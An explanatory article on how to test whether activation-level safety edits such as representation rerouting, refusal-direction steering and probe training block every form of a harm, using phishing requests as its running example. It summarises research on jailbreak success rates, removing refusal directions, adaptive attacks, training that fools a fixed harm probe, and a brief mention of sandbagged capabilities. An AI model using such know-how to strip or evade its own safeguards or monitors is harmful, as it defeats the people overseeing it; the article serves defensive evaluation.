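# How to test whether an activation-level safety edit covers every instance of a harm

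## What is an activation-level safety edit, and what would it mean for one to cover a harm?

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Developers train chat assistants built on these models to refuse harmful requests, but users still find prompts that get around this training ("jailbreaks"). This is one reason researchers have looked for safeguards deeper inside the model. One such safeguard, an activation-level safety edit, changes the numbers that a model computes between reading a request and writing an answer, to stop the model from producing one kind of harm. Engineers tune the edit on a limited set of examples, but the harm takes many more forms than they could collect, so anyone who relies on the edit needs to know how many of those forms it covers.

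### Tokens, layers, activations and directions

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (usually) several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

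x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector for the token at position i. The first addition, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a small neural network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at a given layer for a given token, and the residual stream is the running total that passes from each layer to the next.

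An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction in that space that goes with some behaviour, researchers commonly run the model on two groups of texts, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one candidate vector for each layer at each of several token positions, and chose as the "refusal direction" the candidate that worked best on a further 32 instructions of each sort. Removing this direction from the activations made 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too.

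The dot product measures how much of a direction an activation contains. We compute it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For a toy activation h = (3, 4) and a direction v = (1, 0), which has length 1, h·v = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.

### Edits at run time

A run-time edit alters activations while the model is working and leaves its weights (the numbers fixed in training) alone. The simplest version adds a vector:

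h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. With α = 2, the toy activation moves from (3, 4) to (5, 4). A second version removes a direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v, with v of length 1

This turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), removing the activation's component along v and leaving everything at right angles to v unchanged. A safety edit would add a direction associated with refusal or remove one associated with the harm.

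Adding a direction and removing one are both blunt edits. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at every token, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Removing a direction may not leave a meaningful activation, according to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which reports a model that produced nonsense after the removal. A fixed vector's effect on the output also depends on the activation it is added to and on the layers that follow, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that had a sensible effect on some inputs had a weaker effect, failed or even had the opposite effect on others.

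A gentler variant acts only when it needs to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked with a direction that separates a model's ordinary assistant manner from its behaviour when it plays other characters. Their edit, activation capping, is

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where τ is a threshold. If h·v is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing happens. If h·v is 3 and τ is 5, the edit adds 2v and brings the component up to 5. The researchers applied this at 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and at 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability. That still leaves about two in five of the original harmful responses, on a type of jailbreak that the direction suits well. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the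 threshold by their results on these tests, so the figure may flatter the edit a little.

### Edits by training, and detectors

The other way to edit activations is to train the model's weights so that its activations on harmful text change. Training pushes the activations on a collection of harmful text away from their original values, while keeping those on a collection of harmless text in place. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called representation rerouting. After training, the model runs with no extra step for each token.

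The two kinds of edit are less distinct than they seem. Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the activations at run time. For testing, the resulting activations matter more than whether the edit changes the weights or acts at run time.

Unlike an edit, a detector (or "probe") reads activations and computes a score without changing them. If the score passes a threshold, a separate mechanism intervenes, for instance by cutting off the answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put such probes into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Detecting a harm well does not mean that an edit would prevent it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which concerns false statements rather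 than dangerous ones, steering the activations failed to correct the errors in all seven models tested.

In practice, an edit and a detector can give similar protection. Zou and colleagues compared them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in five settings, from plain requests to strong attacks. Harmful requests succeeded 32.6% of the time on the original model, 9.0% with a simple probe that stopped the answer, 6.8% with a more flexible probe and 3.1% with rerouting. The attacker did not know about the probes, which gave the probes an advantage. If a product uses both an edit and a detector, testing the whole product doesn't show how much the edit contributes, so the tester should also test the edit alone.

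### Coverage and worst-case coverage

Suppose a company wants its chat assistant to stop writing phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. Its engineers collect 200 single-turn English requests for such messages and tune an edit until the model complies with none of them. The edit could be of either kind.

The harm family is all the inputs and contexts that ask for, or could elicit, a phishing message. Someone has to define its boundaries before testing starts. A genuine bank's reminder to change a password falls outside, but a sample message for staff security training is harder to place. Requests to an AI agent, a model that can operate software, should count too. The agent tests of Zou and colleagues include an instruction to email a stranger about a fake $10 million lottery prize, with an email tool ready to send it. Careless boundaries can spoil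 the measurement, for example by counting harmless answers as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked through 160 "harmful" prompts from a well-known evaluation and found among them a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

Coverage is the share of inputs in the harm family, weighted by a stated distribution, on which the edited model does not produce the harm. Coverage depends as much on the distribution as on the family. The distribution might be last month's real traffic or a mix of requests that a test team wrote.

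Worst-case coverage is the stronger claim that no one with a specified level of access and budget can find an input that makes the edited model produce the harm. A single such input found within those limits refutes the claim, however rare that input is.

Suppose engineers draw 10,000 phishing requests from real traffic and the edit stops 9,990 of them, so coverage on that sample is 99.9%. Suppose also that the ten failures share a phrasing that works every time and that anyone can copy. Then the edit never had worst-case coverage. If someone posts the phrasing on a forum and half of next month's requests copy it, ordinary coverage drops to about 50%, even though the model hasn't changed.

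The same 99.9% could also result from a different fault. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the edit might fail about once in a thousand tries on every request. People would then have no reliable phrasing to share, but someone who repeated one request 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting a phishing message. This edit would be slightly weak on every request, whereas an edit with the first fault needs a repair for only one phrasing.

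### How testers count failures

Testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If each request gets one try, coverage is 100% minus the ASR on a sample from the stated distribution. With more tries per request, the ASR measures something different. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that made its word choice very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, with one try per request and a different judge, had put the success rate at 31%.

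The judge is the classifier, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what this does to the result:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. When an edit works well, most of the measured ASR comes from the second term, which counts false alarms. If the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the expected ASR is about 1.1%. That is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the flagged answers are false alarms. A person should read the flagged answers before anyone quotes the figure. Zou and colleagues checked their classifier's labels by hand.

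A threat model is a description of an attacker's knowledge, access and resources. A member of the public typing into a chat window is one threat model, and an expert with a copy of the weights is another. Resources matter a lot. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of Llama-3-8B protected by a prompt filter, with full access to both the model and the filter. Their automated attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.0% when allowed 100 steps and 99.3% when allowed 500.

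A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the edit under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised with knowledge of the edit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that worst-case claims need an adaptive attacker whose computing budget the tester does not artificially limit. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads. Some defences with low attack success rates under static attacks had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks ran on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so 50% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

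### Four kinds of request the phishing edit has not seen

The edit's success on the 200 tuning requests shows only that it works on those requests. Other instances of the harm fall into at least four kinds, and evidence about one kind does not apply to the next.

A rewording asks for the same phishing message in words that none of the 200 requests used. A fresh sample of rewordings is enough to test coverage here, provided the people who write or collect it have not seen the tuning set and state where the sample comes from. A judge with known error rates then gives an estimate of coverage, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

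Testing requests in other languages requires a sample for each language and a baseline from the unedited model. If the unedited model already writes ineffective phishing messages in Korean, a low attack success rate in Korean doesn't show that the edit worked. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by averaging the improvement over the unedited model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, then dividing that average by the improvement in English. A ratio near 1 means that the edit helps about as much in those languages, on average, as it does in English. The average can still hide poor results in one language. Languages with the least training text need particular attention because models tend to be less safe in them (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

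Someone can also spread a request for phishing over a conversation so that no single message asks for it. Single-message tests don't show whether the edit covers this case, however many the engineers run. The tester needs whole conversations and a judge who reads everything the model wrote in them, because the harm may appear only when the replies are read together. Zou and colleagues limit their claim for rerouting to single-turn conversations.

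The last kind is an input that somebody finds by trying variations against the edited model until one works. Such an input may be so strange that no sample of ordinary requests would contain it, so the evidence has to come from adaptive attacks under a stated threat model. One successful attack disproves worst-case coverage, but a failed attack doesn't establish it because, as Chen and colleagues stress, the search may have missed inputs that work. Only a proof could rule those out, and the proofs available so far are narrow. Chen and colleagues added random input changes to one safety detector built on GPT-4o and could guarantee its verdict against changes to about two tokens on average.

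## Why might an edit reach inputs it was never tuned on?

If an edit tuned on 200 phishing requests also works on requests that its engineers never saw, all these requests must share something inside the model. Zou and colleagues made this argument in June 2024, when they introduced representation rerouting (RR), and several later methods build on it.

### The argument from outputs

Zou and colleagues proposed an alternative to adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, collect the prompts that succeed and train the model to refuse them. A model trained this way often fails against attacks that were missing from the collection. Their approach starts from the outputs instead. People can ask for a phishing message in any number of ways, but the model always has to compute a phishing message in order to write one. On this view, a developer doesn't have to find every input that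 triggers the harm and needs only "coverage of a well defined set of such outputs".

They also argue that because a model writes its answer one token at a time, an attacker has to keep control until the answer is complete. A filter on the prompt can act only once, but an edit inside the model can stop the attack at any token.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. Many different inputs lead the model into one internal process that produces the harmful output.
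2. The training examples set off that same process.
3. Moving the activations of that process away from their original values stops the harmful output.
4. The model has no other internal route to the same output.

If all four premises are true, the edit covers the harm family, including inputs nobody has thought of yet. If only the last is false, the edit blocks one route to the harm, but an unusual prompt may still produce it by another. Zou and colleagues don't set out the argument in this form. They state the first premise outright, writing that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", and leave the last unstated.

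### Representation rerouting, step by step

RR uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, as a record of the activations before the edit. Training changes the other only through small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters, or LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged.

RR also uses two collections of text. The harmful set contains short harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety restrictions. They discarded any example whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and attacks that they planned to use for testing. The retain set contains text on which the model should stay as it is: ordinary conversations, prompts from a test for exaggerated refusals and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

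If a model already refuses harmful requests, the request in an example may trigger a refusal, and the activations would then reflect the refusal rather than the harm. The solution was to delete the request and keep the harmful answer, so that the model reads the harmful text without a request to refuse.

Each training step then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of examples from each set, run them through both copies and read the activations at the chosen layers (10 and 20 in the text experiments).
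2. On the harmful text, compare the frozen copy's activation r with the trained copy's activation r' and compute the rerouting loss: Lₛ = ReLU(cos(r, r')), where cos(r, r') = (r·r') / (|r| |r'|).
3. On the retain text, compute the retain loss, which is the distance between the two activations: Lᵣ = |r − r'|.
4. Add the two with weights, L = cₛLₛ + cᵣLᵣ, and adjust the adapters to make L smaller.

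The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Suppose r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, r' is also (3, 4), so the cosine is (9 + 16) / (5 × 5) = 1 and the loss is 1. If training moves r' to (5, 0), the cosine and the loss both fall to 15 / 25 = 0.6. At r' = (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is zero and moving r' further can't reduce it. If r' overshoots to (−3, −4), the cosine is −1, but ReLU makes the loss zero there too. The length of r' doesn't affect the loss, so (40, −30) also gives zero. In the trained models, activations on harmful text often became much longer, although the loss didn't require it.

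The two weights change during training. At step t of T,

cₛ = α(1 − t/2T) and cᵣ = αt/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. Training starts with a weight of almost 10 on rerouting and almost 0 on retention. At step 75 the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the last step both are 5. The model first learns to disrupt the harmful activations, and protecting the harmless ones gradually gains weight. Even when the weights are equal, the two losses can differ in influence, because the retention loss is a distance that can exceed 1, the maximum for the cosine in the rerouting loss.

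Training for 150 steps with 16 examples per batch uses at most 2,400 harmful examples, and the whole run took 20 minutes on one GPU. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful content. Under attack, an edited model often begins a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text.

### The 2024 results on text

Zou and colleagues tested RR on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with plain requests and with nine attacks that had no part in the training data. The average ASR over these ten settings fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3. Six of the ten settings, described by what the attacker can do, came out like this:

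| Setting | Mistral, original | Mistral with RR | Llama-3, original | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Another model rewrites the request, seeing only the answers | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised text in the prompt | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the first words of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
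| Optimised input vectors in place of text | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Attacker alters activations inside the model | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Across all ten settings, results ranged from 0% to 23.3% for the edited Mistral and from 0% to 9.6% for the edited Llama-3. Mistral's worst result came from an attacker who sees only the model's answers. That 23.3% matters more than the average for a claim of worst-case coverage.

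The best evidence for this argument comes from comparing RR with a version of Mistral adversarially trained against attacks that add optimised text to the prompt. On those attacks, the adversarially trained model did better than RR, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.8% against 11.2%. But its ASR was 59.9% when another model rewrote the requests and 68.7% on one further attack, where RR's was 17.5%. Its average ASR was 31.7%. RR's training on harmful outputs carried over to new attacks much better than training on one kind of attack did.

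Zou and colleagues call these attacks "unseen", but that description needs qualifying. The training text contained no attacks, but they chose RR's settings, such as α, using results on static attacks from the validation set of HarmBench, the benchmark they then tested on. It is hard to say how much this helped. A benchmark that had played no part in the choice would have tested generalisation more cleanly.

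These results are also two years old and come from small models. Researchers have since adopted RR as a baseline for newer defences. *JPU* (2026), which proposes one such defence, still describes RR as a general protection against diverse attacks. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) calls RR's performance surprisingly strong but notes that it tends to refuse harmless requests.

### Which premises have evidence behind them?

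Zou and colleagues tested whether the training examples set off the right process. When they expanded the harmful training set with text that gets past Llama-3's refusals, the average attack success rate across six attacks fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, so the choice of examples matters. A separate experiment with categories of harm showed that protection depends on how close the training examples are to the harm being tested.

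There is fairly direct evidence that moving the activations stops the harm. Zou and colleagues started the edited Llama-3's answer with the opening words of instructions for a bomb or a drug, then compared its activations with the original model's. Before the model had written a word of its own, the activations were almost the same at layer 5, but their cosine similarity changed sharply from layer 10, the first layer the training had targeted. The low success rates show that harmful answers mostly stopped as well. The model may still be able to produce them. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that RR left a test model's hidden ability to answer exam questions "gated, not destroyed".

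The evidence that many inputs lead to a single process is more indirect. The edit was trained without attacks but worked on nearly all of them, which suggests that the processes they lead to overlap a good deal. An example in the paper's appendix complicates this. When a drug's name was spelled normally in the opening words, the edited Mistral's activations changed while it was still reading them. With hyphens between the letters of the name, the activations changed only after the model had started to write, and the cosine fell only slightly. RR still interrupted the answer, but the small change in spelling altered when and how the edit took effect. This is a reason to test rewordings rather than assume they all produce similar activations.

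Failed attacks can't establish that no other route exists, so that premise remains an assumption. Even if other routes exist, coverage can still be high if ordinary requests rarely take them. But worst-case coverage fails as soon as an attacker finds one, and the 2024 experiments offer little support for claiming worst-case coverage.

### Removing knowledge instead of blocking outputs

RR developed out of a method with a different aim. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security from a model, so that even a successful jailbreak would find nothing dangerous to extract. One edition of the paper calls their method CUT; later work calls it RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. On hazardous text it trains the model to minimise

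|r' − αu|

where u is a fixed random direction and α is a large number. With u = (1, 0) and α = 100, training would push every hazardous activation towards the point (100, 0). RMU therefore sends all harmful text to one destination, while RR is satisfied with any activation at right angles to the original. Both methods hold the activations on harmless text in place.

Li and colleagues also measured success differently, by looking for a drop in correct answers to 4,157 multiple-choice questions without a loss of general ability. They reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks recovered the knowledge.

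Removing knowledge is a stronger goal than blocking an output, and if it succeeds, other routes to the harm matter little. But it suits some harms much better than others. Writing a phishing message takes very little special knowledge, and a model that can write a bank's genuine reminder to change a password already has most of what it needs. Li and colleagues warn that in computer security, defenders and attackers use the same knowledge, so removing it hurts both.

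Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in place of their own. On Mistral it was more robust than RR, with an average ASR of 2.8% over six attacks against 7.0%, but the model scored lower on a test of conversation, 7.1 against 7.5. On Llama-3 the training did not converge. RR's advantage was thus a better balance between safety and usefulness. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of RMU's difficulty to pushing activations without regard to which features they carry when harmful and harmless knowledge overlap, and proposes a selective version.

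### Training against nearby activations

A new prompt can affect the answer only through the activations it produces. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used this fact to train for unseen prompts without having to write any. For each training prompt x, their method first searches for a latent perturbation δ, a small change to the activations, that makes a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible:

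minimise over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with |δ| no larger than a bound ε

Here f is the part of the model that turns the prompt into activations, g is the part that turns activations into an answer, and L is small when the model gives the specified answer. The method then adjusts the model's weights θ so that the model gives the harmless answer y in spite of the perturbation:

minimise over θ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

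If a prompt produces the activation (3, 4) and ε is 1, the search may move it as far as (3.6, 4.8), and the model must also learn to refuse from there. In practice, the search perturbs four layers at once.

This suggests a different reason why an edit might generalise. An unseen request may produce activations close to those of some training request, even if the instances of the harm don't all share one process. The protection extends about as far as ε, and a request in another language, or one spread over ten messages, may not fall within that distance.

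Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a combination of latent adversarial training, refusal training and adversarial training on the model's input vectors. Success rates on plain requests and five attacks fell from between 8.6% and 48.8% to between 0% and 6.8%. Because the methods were combined, these figures don't show how much the latent part contributed. Refusal training alone had cut the highest of the six rates from 48.8% to 13.5%. The automatic judge probably overcounted successes, since a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the answers it flagged were false alarms. But the researchers still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the trained model, so the training did not cover the worst case.

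### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, kept RR's comparison with the original model but replaced the loss. Theirs has four terms:

- a penalty for moving activations on safe text, as in RR;
- a reward for moving activations on unsafe text, measured as distance, so that the reward keeps growing where RR's loss would have stopped at a right angle;
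- a reward for making the activations on different unsafe prompts resemble one another, which should lead to consistent refusals in place of random text;
- a penalty for changing the model's word probabilities on safe text.

Yousefpour and colleagues report reductions in attack success rate of up to 95%. That is a best case, so it can't be compared with RR's average reductions of 87% and 90%. They claim the best overall results against attackers with access to the model's internals, but describe performance against attackers without that access only as "reasonable".

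*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) lists methods related to RR, including one by Simko and colleagues (2025) that uses contrastive training to separate safe and unsafe representations, and one by Yu and colleagues (2025) that trains the model while removing its refusal direction.

The probe study itself, from September 2026, offers the most interesting test of the argument. Its method trains a model against a detector of harm. For an activation h, a probe computes the score z = w·h + b, where w is a direction and b a constant, and a score above zero counts as harmful. Each token in the model's answer then adds

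max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss. A token with z = 2 costs 3, and a token with z = −1 or lower costs nothing. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless conversations. RR trains on harmful text that somebody prepared beforehand, whereas this method trains on answers that the model writes itself, so the activations are those that occur when the model is actually responding to a request.

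The researchers first kept the probe fixed throughout training. The probe loss fell to zero, but the model kept giving harmful answers, with an average harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had shifted harmful and harmless activations together until the probe classified both as safe. A new probe could still separate them as easily as before.

An edit can move the activations on harmful text a long way and leave the harm intact. RR also measures movement from a fixed reference, the frozen copy, so it could have failed this way. Its behavioural results show that it did not, at least on the attacks tested. But a low training loss or a large change in cosines is not enough to show that an edit works.

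Refitting the probe after every update to the model fixed the problem. The study tested this on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no refusal training to speak of, and on a Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the refusal behaviour. The version with 16 probes, which together can mark out a curved boundary, gave these average harmfulness scores on 40 new harmful prompts:

| Setting | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Llama 3 without refusals, before | Llama 3, after |
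|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Optimised text in the prompt | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Attacker supplies the first words of the answer | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusal training intact, scored 0.59 when the attacker supplied the first words, so the probe-trained version was much safer against that attack. But the probe-trained version rarely refused outright. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one probe-trained model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from Mistral, were garbled text.

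The researchers write that "these attacks cannot establish model security", because the attacks were not adaptive. They cite earlier work in which attacks optimised against this kind of defence bypassed it, and they call their own results a proof of concept.

Two further experiments gave the attacker access to the weights. In the first, searching for refusal directions and removing them raised the ordinary Llama 3's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes by no more than 0.07. In the second, fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama 3 model trained with 16 probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 stayed at about 0.12. The probe training may have added only a small change on top of a model without refusals, and the new training overrode it. The researchers have not tested this explanation.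 A developer who fine-tunes the edited model for an unrelated purpose could lose the protection without noticing.

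## Is a harm represented as one thing that a single edit could reach?

The argument that an edit will generalise depends on many different requests triggering the same internal process in a model. Suppose instead that some phishing requests trigger one process and the rest trigger another, and that the 200 tuning examples trigger only the first. An edit that disables the first process leaves the second working. If 70% of phishing requests use the first, coverage stays near 70% however well the edit disables it, unless the model refuses some of the other 30% anyway.

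A single edit can still be enough when a harm involves several representations. A phishing message has to imitate a trusted sender and ask for something valuable. If a model represents these separately, disabling either one spoils the message. An edit has to reach both representations only when each can produce the harm alone. Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing one representation and checking whether the behaviour survives. Most have tested refusal this way rather than a harm, probably because refusals are easy to count.

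### From one direction to a cone

The best evidence for a single representation comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who sharply reduced refusals in 13 chat models by removing one direction. Their method subtracts one average from another, which always gives a single vector, whatever the model contains. The evidence is therefore the large effect of removing that vector.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They looked for vectors that would make refusals more likely when added. Removing the vectors should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, but leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged. The optimised vectors had fewer side effects than the averaged ones. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA,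 a test of truthful answering, but 52.8 with the averaged direction removed and 56.7 with the optimised one removed. The averaged direction apparently included some things that have little to do with refusal.

The researchers also searched for whole regions of refusal directions. If b₁ to b_N are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the cone they span contains every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

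If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains those two directions and every direction between them, such as (0.6, 0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with several dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

So refusal doesn't have just one direction. But the cones don't show that refusal survives when one direction is removed, because the search selected directions whose removal reduces refusal. If a harm had a cone like this, a developer could disrupt it by removing any one of many directions, which would make an edit easier.

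A bigger problem for a single edit is that Wollschläger and colleagues, in the same paper, also looked for and found several directions that control refusal and don't affect one another when one is removed. These are better evidence of separate mechanisms than directions that are merely at right angles, which later layers can mix. Suppose a layer adds twice the first entry of an activation to the second, so that (3, 4) becomes (3, 10). If we set the first entry to zero beforehand, (0, 4) stays (0, 4). Removing the first entry has also cut the second from 10 to 4, although the two directions are at right angles.

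### Eleven directions from eleven kinds of request

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They sorted requests that a model should decline into 11 categories. Six contain unsafe or inappropriate requests, such as asking for help with crimes. Four contain requests that a model can't properly answer, for example because they are incomplete or assume that the model has a body. The last comes from a benchmark for over-refusal. For each category, the researchers computed a direction from 32 of its requests and 32 harmless ones, using Arditi and colleagues' averaging method.

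On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from fresh samples of the same category had average cosines of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. However, the lowest values came from pairs that included harmless requests. Among the six unsafe or inappropriate categories, the cosines ranged from 0.51 to 0.92, and hate speech and crime were the closest pair.

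In a simple model where each kind of request depends on its own direction, removing one direction leaves a share 1 − c² of the component along another, where c is the cosine between them. At a cosine of 0.92, that share is about 15%, so an edit aimed at hate speech would also remove most of the direction for crime. At 0.51, it is 74%, so most of the second direction would remain.

The measured behaviour was less tidy. Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety requests and counted how many requests of each kind the models still refused. Some of the results were:

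| Requests | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| General harmful requests | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Safety concerns, from another benchmark | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Tasks the model has no means to do | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |

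The researchers report that the models still refused roughly 0.3 to 0.5 of non-safety requests after the removal, although individual results go as low as 0.11. These requests were mostly impossible or unclear, so the refusals are weak evidence on whether one edit would cover several harms. The results for safety concerns are more relevant. Llama still refused 43% of those requests, which suggests that the safety direction missed part of what makes it refuse them. But each test set had only 47 such requests, and the researchers chose ones that Gemma refused, without recording how many Llama and Qwen had refused before the removal.

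Removing the direction for a single category had much less effect. On a pool of requests from all 11 categories, all of which Gemma normally refuses, removing any one category's direction eliminated at most 14.1% of the refusals. Removing a direction derived from 32 selected harmful requests on mixed topics eliminated 75.8%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a core, which a direction captures only if it is derived from varied requests.

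This is uncertain, because the selected requests came from the same dataset as the category of general harmful requests, whose direction eliminated only 1.8% of refusals. A difference between harms can't explain that gap, so some of the category directions may have been poor estimates. The paper's summary table also lists a direction drawn evenly from all 11 categories as eliminating between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, but in the appendix those figures belong to other ways of choosing requests. On the same three models, the evenly drawn directions averaged between 27.0% and 45.8%, depending on the model and on how many requests came from each category.

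Adding directions gave much more uniform results. At high strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The main difference was in the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. It always cited its own limitations with the direction from requests that treat it as a person, and always cited safety with the direction from general harmful requests. An edit that adds a refusal direction might therefore cover many harms even if the direction came from one narrow kind of request, but at this strength it also makes the model refuse nearly all harmless requests.

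### Looking for a single component

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for the decision to refuse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one setting, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, and Kwon tried to predict from the activations which requests it refused. Kwon measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best single direction, found by searching every layer and several token positions, reached 0.727. A linear probe fitted to the whole activation reached about 0.85.

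Kwon's inference that the decision is spread over several directions doesn't follow from the AUC figures, because a linear probe also uses just one direction. The gap shows that subtracting averages didn't find the most predictive direction, but one direction could still carry the decision. The gap is also uncertain because the sample is only 70 requests, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.33. Another small model, SmolLM2, showed no gap.

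Kwon's removal experiments are more convincing. Attention consists of many small parallel units called heads. Switching off any one of the model's 336 heads left refusals unchanged. Switching off all the heads in a middle layer also left them unchanged, while switching off the first layer's heads produced gibberish. A check on a 14-billion-parameter model also found no single component whose removal stopped refusals without breaking the rest of the model. Kwon didn't test individual neurons in the MLPs, so a compact mechanism could still be there.

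The head experiments suggest that refusal has backup mechanisms. Joad and colleagues cite a similar finding by Prakash and colleagues (2026), that some refusal features stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. Backups are helpful for refusal, but if a harm had them, an edit could disable everything that was active on the tuning examples and the model could still produce the harm through a mechanism that no measurement on the unedited model had revealed.

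### Refusing a request and producing the harm

None of these experiments examines how a model writes a phishing message. A model could have one direction for refusal and dozens of processes for writing harmful text, or the reverse. Even recognising that a request is harmful seems to be separate from refusing it.

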